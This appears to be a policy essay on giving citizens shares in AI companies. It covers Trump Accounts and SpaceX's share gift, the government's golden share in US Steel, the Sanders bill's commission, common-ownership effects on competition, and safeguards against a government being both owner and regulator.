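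The law gave no shares to anyone born after 18 December 1971. Some corporations later voted to issue shares to younger people, which diluted the older shareholders' stakes. In the other corporations, younger people had to wait to receive shares as a gift or an inheritance. Roemer's scheme avoids this by returning shares to the treasury at death, though parents then could not leave their shares to their children.

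### What a Trump Account is

The United States already has individual accounts that could hold AI shares. Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 as a type of retirement account for children. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations* (2025) sets out the basic rules. A child needs a Social Security number and must be under 18 at the end of the year the account is set up. The government adds $1,000 for US citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Family, friends and employers can together put in up to $5,000 a year.

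Nobody can normally withdraw money before the year the child turns 18. After that, the account follows ordinary retirement rules, including a 10 percent extra tax on most withdrawals before age 59½, with exceptions for uses such as higher education and a first home. The owner can still sell everything and spend the money, so the design only delays a sale.

In October 2026 the Treasury automatically enrolled more than 60 million children in Trump Accounts (PBS News, 2026, *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions*), bringing the total to about 70 million. Parents still have to claim an account to access the contributions (Cirrone, 2026, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*), and they must also act to get the $1,000 (Almazora, 2026, *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*). Britain's experience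 suggests that many won't. In 2024 its tax authority counted more than 670,000 young adults who had not claimed their Child Trust Funds, which held about £2,200 on average.

Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion by 1 December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That averages about $130 per child, but the money is unevenly spread. If shares return 5 percent a year after inflation, a newborn's $1,000 will grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose parents also add $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. The $1,000 gives poor children some capital, but the contribution rules let richer families build up far more.

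### Getting AI shares into the accounts

By law, cash contributions can go only into cheap index funds that track mainly American companies. Proposed rules in the Federal Register repeat a ban on single-industry indexes, which excludes a fund made up only of AI companies. A child with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund still has about $400 in eight large technology companies.

Donated shares are an exception. Officials were already discussing gifts of stock from billionaires in May, and the social policy scholars Huang and Roll (2026) noted that the prospect alarmed many people. In September the Treasury issued temporary rules that allow them. Almazora (2026), in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*, explains that families can't refuse the shares. They generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first,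 even if the company is in trouble.

The Treasury's reason for the holding period is that donors want families to care how the company fares. Donors also benefit, because families can't all sell at once and push down the price of the shares the donors still own. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute objects that families can neither choose the asset nor sell it. The rules may not survive a lawsuit. The Treasury argues that a gift of stock does not break the index-fund requirement because the account spends no money on it, but Jane Ditelberg of the investment firm Northern Trust thinks this could be challenged.

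SpaceX, which owns xAI, has made the largest pledge so far. On 25 November SpaceX (2026) committed one newly issued share to every "currently active" account, and Elon Musk promised to match it from his own holding. If all 70 million accounts qualified, the two pledges would be worth nearly $18 billion, or $255 per child, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share* (Lin, 2026). SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts qualify, and the plan may need government approval. The company intends to transfer its shares in December, and Musk's should follow in June 2027.

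The gift would make American children the owners of about 1 percent of SpaceX, more than any 2026 proposal for a common fund has delivered. Half of it would come from new shares, which would dilute existing shareholders by about 0.5 percent. But the donated shares carry one vote each, while another class carries ten. Even if every family voted the same way, the children would have about 0.2 percent of the votes, and Musk would still control roughly 82 percent.

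Musk also says he will give every child another share each year. A child who received 18 of these shares would have about $2,300 at the November price, but Musk has not explained how the annual gift would work and could stop it at any time. The share price also changes quickly. It fell from $146.03 in mid-October to $127.44 on the day of SpaceX's announcement, which reduced the value of the two promised shares by $37.

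### Equity parked with the government

The investor Scott Stanford argues for individual ownership in an opinion article for The Information, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*. He complains that the OpenAI talks, the Intel stake and the Sanders bill all end with "equity parked with the government". In his view, these plans don't cover how ordinary people would acquire shares, keep them and get money out of them.

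This criticism applies to Intel, since the Commerce Department holds the government's shares and they have paid citizens nothing. It applies less to the Sanders bill, which describes a yearly payout, though Congress would have to approve the money each time. A common fund can also give citizens a stake of their own. Bruenig's plan would give every adult a share in the fund that pays a dividend but can't be sold.

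Trump Accounts address only part of Stanford's complaint. They put shares in a child's name, but the child receives no money until adulthood, and a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI gets nothing. If the government put the 5 percent stakes in the four developers into the accounts, each of today's children would receive about $6,200, but children born later would need another gift. A common fund with the same shares and a 5 percent payout rule could instead give about $6,000 to each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born every year, for as long as the fund kept its value. Those children would own their money outright, and anyone who spent it all at 18 would not reduce what later children received.

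### What surveys have asked

In autumn 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults whether they supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a way to help people who lose their jobs because of AI. Forty-eight percent supported it and 52 percent opposed it. Most supporters wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

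In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center asked 11,001 adults about the federal government paying every adult citizen about $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked. The question did not mention AI. Forty-five percent were in favour and 54 percent were opposed.

Neither question mentioned shares or a public fund, and both surveys are older than the 2026 proposals. People may feel differently about a dividend on something they own than about a government benefit. Alaskans defended their dividend in a 1999 advisory vote, when about 83 percent voted against letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services.

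## When the government is both owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company also makes and enforces the rules for it. Its shares may carry votes or a veto, which it can use openly. Officials may also get their way privately, because managers don't want to quarrel with a shareholder who can block their next product. And if the shares pay for something voters value, holding the company back leaves the government less money for it.

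### The veto over US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion. To win national security approval, the companies gave the US government a golden share. The government can't sell this share and earns nothing from it, according to the law firm Cravath. But the president can use it to stop US Steel from moving jobs overseas, closing or idling plants, or dropping planned investments under most conditions, as Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) explains.

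US Steel's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that while Trump is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he chooses, and under any other president it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter's wording differs from the White House's statement that the share belonged to whoever was president.

The administration used its new power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, an Illinois plant with about 800 workers. Paoli (2025) reports in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the company's chief executive. The company reversed its decision without the president having to issue a veto. The White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the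 president invoking his golden share authority", Transport Topics reported.

The golden share also lets the government appoint one member of US Steel's board. S&P Global reported that the companies had described this person as an independent director. In November, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer who had warned Intel not to mistake its talks with the government for a negotiation. Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel but not of the administration. The same letter authorized another Commerce official, William Kimmitt, to exercise the veto.

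The United Steelworkers union opposed the golden share at first, but the veto may have helped it in this year's contract talks. The union entered the talks with some protection against plant closures and overseas moves, which it would normally have had to bargain for. However, the veto doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law, whose article Portside republished, that the company might also be more cautious about wages and health care, because it now needs permission to change its plans if business worsens.

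A government loses no money when it uses a golden share. If it vetoes the closure of an unneeded plant and the plant loses $100 million a year, Nippon Steel bears the whole loss. A government with 10 percent of the ordinary shares would bear $10 million of that loss, so it would have some reason to ask whether the plant was worth keeping open. For AI safety, the lack of a financial interest could be an advantage. A golden share in OpenAI could require the company to get government consent before releasing certain models or moving its technology abroad, and the government would lose no dividends by refusing. But a golden share lets the government veto only specified decisions, and a veto can't force a company to do safety research.

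### Pressure that leaves no record

An older case shows how politicians can influence a company the government partly owns. In June 2009 the government was rescuing General Motors and taking about 60 percent of its shares, and the Treasury had promised to stay out of GM's daily business. GM planned to close a parts warehouse in Norton, Massachusetts. Barney Frank, who represented the area, chaired the House committee responsible for financial rescues but had no GM shares to vote. He spoke to GM's chief executive, and the company kept the warehouse open for more than a year longer.

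Granite City is the clearest documented case of government influence among the companies with federal stakes today. It is hard to tell how much of that influence comes from the government's shares, because it can also put pressure on companies in which it owns nothing. Before the government had a stake in Intel, Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign. The government later promised to support Intel's board in most votes, but that promise doesn't cover informal pressure such as phone calls.

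A government can also demand shares in a company over which it already has regulatory power. In June 2026 Trump suggested that the government take 15 percent of the railway company that would result from the $71.5 billion merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, which a federal board has to approve. Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, said he had not discussed the idea directly with Trump and that the companies did not need anybody's help (Blum, 2026, *Union Pacific CEO responds to Trump idea for U.S. stake*).

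Outsiders seldom learn about this kind of pressure. The notes of Shapiro's call with Intel became public only because a shareholder sued. Norway tries to limit the problem in companies the state owns directly, such as the oil producer Equinor, of which it owns two-thirds. Ministers are supposed to act as owners only through the shareholders' meeting, where other investors can see what they do. The United States has no such rule for its new stakes.

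### Would an owner delay a risky model?

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion, and a three-month delay to its next model would reduce its value by 2 percent, or $20 billion. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $1 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake would lose $10 billion. If similar delays reduced the value of every company in Sanders's estimate by 2 percent, the $7 trillion fund would lose $140 billion.

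That loss would cut each citizen's yearly payment from $1,023 to about $1,003, and few people would knowingly accept a serious danger for $20 a year. But if the companies became ten times as valuable, the same percentage loss would cost each person about $205 a year, or $820 for a family of four. The conflict between safety and income would therefore grow as the fund became more successful and people came to rely on it.

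A regulator that considered everyone's interests would weigh the whole $20 billion against the harm that a delay might prevent, whoever owned the company, so in theory a government stake should not change its decision. The stake makes a difference if officials care more about the government's own losses than about those of private investors, which is the vested interest that Axios warned about.

Public ownership could also make a company more careful. If a model helped criminals do $3 trillion of damage and its developer went bankrupt, private owners would lose only their $1 trillion company, and other people would bear most of the harm. Citizens would bear both losses, as owners of the fund and as victims. Officials who saw themselves as representing citizens would therefore take fewer risks than private owners, but officials who considered only the fund's value would take about the same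 risks.

Evidence from other industries suggests that governments are lenient with organisations they own. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how public and private facilities in the United States complied with clean air and safe drinking water laws. Publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. Local governments owned many of these facilities outright and ran them as public services, so the comparison with a minority stake in a profitable AI company is loose. Still, the findings show that public ownership doesn't reliably make an organisation safer.

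A stake in only one developer would also give the government a reason to favour that company. If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would gain if it delayed Anthropic's model and customers switched to OpenAI. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that a stake would hurt competition between the labs and amount to a government stamp of approval. Equal stakes in every developer would remove this incentive.

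A government that owns part of an AI developer might also be tempted to rescue it from failure to protect its investment. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for this, but the ban doesn't cover other federal money.

### The commission in the Sanders bill

Under the U.S. Senate text, a seven-member commission would vote half the shares in every large AI company. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists that congressional leaders drew up. The Senate majority leader would supply names for four seats: the chair, a representative of labour, an AI expert, and a representative of public safety or national security. The speaker of the House would supply names for the vice-chair, an experienced manager of a pension or similar fund, and a privacy expert.

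No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. This limit protects the minority party less than it appears to, because its leaders would not draw up any of the lists. When one party controls both houses, as Democrats will from January 2027, that party's leaders could fill the other three seats with independents who share their views. The president could object only by choosing a different name from the list, and the bill sets no minimum number of names.

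The rules against personal conflicts are stricter. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job at one for five years after leaving. They would serve five-year terms, but the bill doesn't stagger them, so the first seven terms would end at about the same time and the leaders then in office could replace the whole commission.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these five goals, and they don't include earning a high return for citizens. Suppose a company planned to sell a system that would replace 100,000 call centre workers. The commission could oppose the sale to protect those workers, but profits from such systems would fund the dividend meant to compensate them.

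The commission would choose the fund's representatives on each company's board. These directors could put the five goals ahead of profit even if this hurt the company and its other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. This rule would override state law and the company's charter. For example, if a fund director voted to hold back a dangerous model, investors could not challenge the decision on the ground that it put public safety first.

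Schneier on Security quotes Sanders as describing the aim as "equal representation" on each board. The text could produce much more than that, because the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. In an ordinary contested election, the candidates with the most votes win. If the fund casts 50 percent of all possible votes for its candidates and holders of another 5 percent don't vote, the remaining shareholders have 45 percent, so the fund would win every seat.

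The bill could also create a deadlock at Anthropic. Companies would have to give the fund as many shares of each class as other owners hold. This presumably includes Class T, whose single share elects most of Anthropic's directors. The commission and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would then have one vote each, and neither could elect those directors without the other.

Citizens would elect members of Congress, congressional leaders would propose the commissioners, and the commissioners would choose the directors. A voter who disliked a decision at OpenAI would be several steps away from anyone who could change it.

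### When the president can dismiss commissioners

The bill would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule with the same wording that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

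Whether the ruling would apply to the AI commission depends on whether casting shareholder votes is an executive power. The Court did not define the limits of that power, but it said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Examples include issuing regulations, deciding cases and suing people on behalf of the United States.

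The commission would do none of these things. It would sit inside the Treasury and use its votes to impose goals set by Congress on private companies, and a court would probably see that as carrying out the law. Its defenders could argue that it would only use the rights of an ordinary shareholder, as a state pension fund does, but an ordinary shareholder doesn't acquire half a company through a tax or appoint directors whom other owners can't sue.

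In a separate case the same day, the Supreme Court did let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection, because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI fund could hardly claim a similar history.

If a court struck down only the protection against dismissal, the president would gain great influence over the whole AI industry. The bill doesn't require a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, so a president could dismiss four and leave three allies to vote half the shares in every large developer. Replacements would have to come from the congressional lists, but the president might choose to leave the seats empty.

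According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a minimum number of members to be present or a larger majority for each decision. Both rules would help here. If five commissioners had to agree, the largest party's four members could not act alone, and a president who dismissed three commissioners would leave too few to decide anything. The companies' other shareholders would be in control until the Senate confirmed new members. That would frustrate supporters of public control, but it would be safer than letting one politician direct every developer.

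### Owning half of every rival

A fund that owned half of every AI company could also weaken competition among them. Economists call this the common ownership problem. Suppose developers A and B each earn $10 billion a year, and A is considering a price cut that would win customers from B.

| | Before the price cut | After the price cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | $10 billion | $13 billion | +$3 billion |
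| B's profit | $10 billion | $3 billion | −$7 billion |
| Private owners' half of A | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Fund's half of both companies | $10 billion | $8 billion | −$2 billion |

A's private owners want the price cut, but the fund does better without it. If π(A) and π(B) are the two profits, the fund's share is

½ × π(A) + ½ × π(B),

so it gains from a price cut only if A wins more than B loses. If A's managers gave equal weight to the fund and to private owners who held no shares in B, they would try to maximise

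π(A) + ½ × π(B).

They would treat each dollar that B lost as a loss of 50 cents to A. The price cut would look like a loss of $0.5 billion instead of a gain of $3 billion, and customers would keep paying the higher price. If a fund owned 5 percent of each company, the same calculation would count each dollar B lost as less than one cent, so this problem is serious for the Sanders bill but negligible for a gift of the size Altman suggested.

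The best-known evidence comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied American routes on which the competing airlines had several of the same large investors, such as BlackRock and Vanguard. They estimated that fares were about 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners. To test whether ownership was the cause, they compared routes after BlackRock bought another large fund manager in 2009. Fares rose more on routes where the purchase increased the overlap in ownership.

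Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone dispute this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The earlier study measured overlap by combining who owns each airline with each airline's share of passengers on the route. They found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. This is a serious problem for the original result, because fares and passenger shares affect each other whoever owns the airlines. The original result also depended on assumptions about how much control shareholders have while an airline is bankrupt.

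The airline dispute is about investors who typically held less than a tenth of each company and had no board seats. Even if such investors don't affect prices, an owner with half the votes and a large part of every board could. If a single buyer acquired controlling stakes in several rivals, competition authorities would normally treat it much like a merger.

The bill tries to prevent this by barring the commission from using its votes in rival companies in a way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," how they compete. The commission could not, for example, tell OpenAI and Anthropic to raise their prices together. But A's managers don't need instructions to see that their largest shareholder would lose from a price war, and a commission that never asked for lower prices would break no rule. The bill also sets no penalty for coordination.

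The commission's goals may protect customers better than the ban does. The commission would have to promote fair competition and would have no duty to maximise profit. Citizens would also be customers. If the price cut in the example saved customers $9 billion, and half of that went to Americans, citizens would save $4.5 billion and lose $2 billion through the fund. A commission that cared about citizens' total gain would support the cut, but one that worried about the next dividend might not.

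Overlapping ownership has one possible advantage for safety. If A loses $2 billion of profit by delaying a risky model, and B gains $1.8 billion of it, A's private owners lose $1 billion but the fund, which owns half of each company, loses only $0.1 billion. An owner of all the developers has much less reason to want any of them to race ahead. But the ban on coordination might stop the commission from using this advantage, because a decision to make every developer wait would affect how they compete. Congress could add an exception for safety, or make the delay a legal requirement for all developers.

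### The case for public votes and the case for distance

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argue that the main reason for the public to own shares is the votes that come with them. They expect the money to be modest, perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations. But voters now have no say in whether an AI model is designed more to hold users' attention than to be accurate, or whether a data centre runs on gas or wind. A public director could raise such questions before the company decided. Shares can also work faster than regulation. They cite Granite City, where the government got results within months, while federal grants and lawsuits often take years.

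They admit that a government might misuse its votes by always supporting the managers or by pushing companies to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress supervise how officials vote the shares, as it supervises regulation. Supervision would be harder after *Slaughter*, because Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing officials over their votes. It could still hold hearings, refuse to confirm replacements, or change the law if it had enough votes to overcome a veto.

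The opposing view dates back to the 1930s, when Congress debated investing Social Security's reserves. Republican Senator Arthur Vandenberg supported the programme but feared that a large government portfolio would concentrate too much power in Washington. Some supporters of the New Deal had similar worries, according to the Hoover Institution essay. The essay recommends Canada's pension fund as a model. An independent process selects that fund's directors for their expertise, and the directors, not ministers, choose the managers and set investment policy. The federal government can't change the fund's legislation without broad agreement from the provinces.

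Norway's politicians similarly set general goals for the country's fund without deciding how it votes at particular companies. Wilkins and Tucker note that the government has told the fund to press companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and that the fund uses its votes to limit executive pay.

This works partly because Norway owns an average of only 1.5 percent of each company. If it voted badly or not at all, other shareholders would usually decide the matter anyway. A fund with half the votes can't stay neutral, because its vote usually decides the result and abstaining leaves the decision to founders and other private owners. Independent experts would still have to decide how much risk or unemployment to accept in return for profit, and voters have good reason to want a say in that. Strict distance therefore suits a small stake much better than a 50 percent one.

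### Separating control from income

The government doesn't need shares to stop a dangerous model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block such models, though none had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Unlike a shareholder vote, such a law would apply equally to companies with no public shareholding, and companies could challenge decisions in court.

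If a law like this protected the public, the fund could hold non-voting shares and concentrate on income. The United States already does something similar with the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal workers. The U.S. Code bars government agencies from voting the plan's shares, so the outside firms that manage the investments vote them.

Giving the public non-voting shares doesn't change who controls a company. A founder with 30 percent of the votes would still have 30 percent after the Sanders tax, even though half the company's value had moved to the public. Bruenig objects to abstaining for this reason, but the objection matters less if a law already limits what the founder can do.

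Independent trustees could instead vote the shares on the public's behalf. During the financial crisis, the government received nearly 80 percent of the votes in the insurer AIG. In 2009 the Federal Reserve, which also regulated banks, put that stake into a trust and appointed three trustees to vote it for the Treasury's benefit, so the officials lending to AIG did not control the votes. But critics in Congress questioned the trustees' independence because all three had ties to the Federal Reserve. A similar trust for AI shares would need trustees whom neither the president nor the companies could choose alone. After *Slaughter*, the courts might not accept limits on dismissing those trustees.

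Publishing votes is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Under the Sanders bill, the commission would publish its votes at least quarterly and report annually on the positions its directors had taken, leaving out confidential company information. Norway's practice of publishing votes five days before a meeting is better, because other investors and the press can object before the result is decided.

| Safeguard | Effect on votes and vetoes | Effect on informal pressure | Effect on the financial interest |
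|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Removes the votes | None | None |
| Independent trustees | Takes the votes away from politicians | Some, if politicians can't dismiss the trustees | Little, because the budget or dividend still depends on share prices |
| Published votes | Exposes misuse | None, unless officials also publish their calls and meetings with companies | None |

These safeguards do little to reduce the government's financial interest in AI developers, but owning a wider range of companies would. If AI developers made up a tenth of the public fund, a safety rule that cut their value by 2 percent would cost the fund only 0.2 percent. The government would then have little to gain from allowing a dangerous model, though citizens would also receive less if the developers became extremely profitable.
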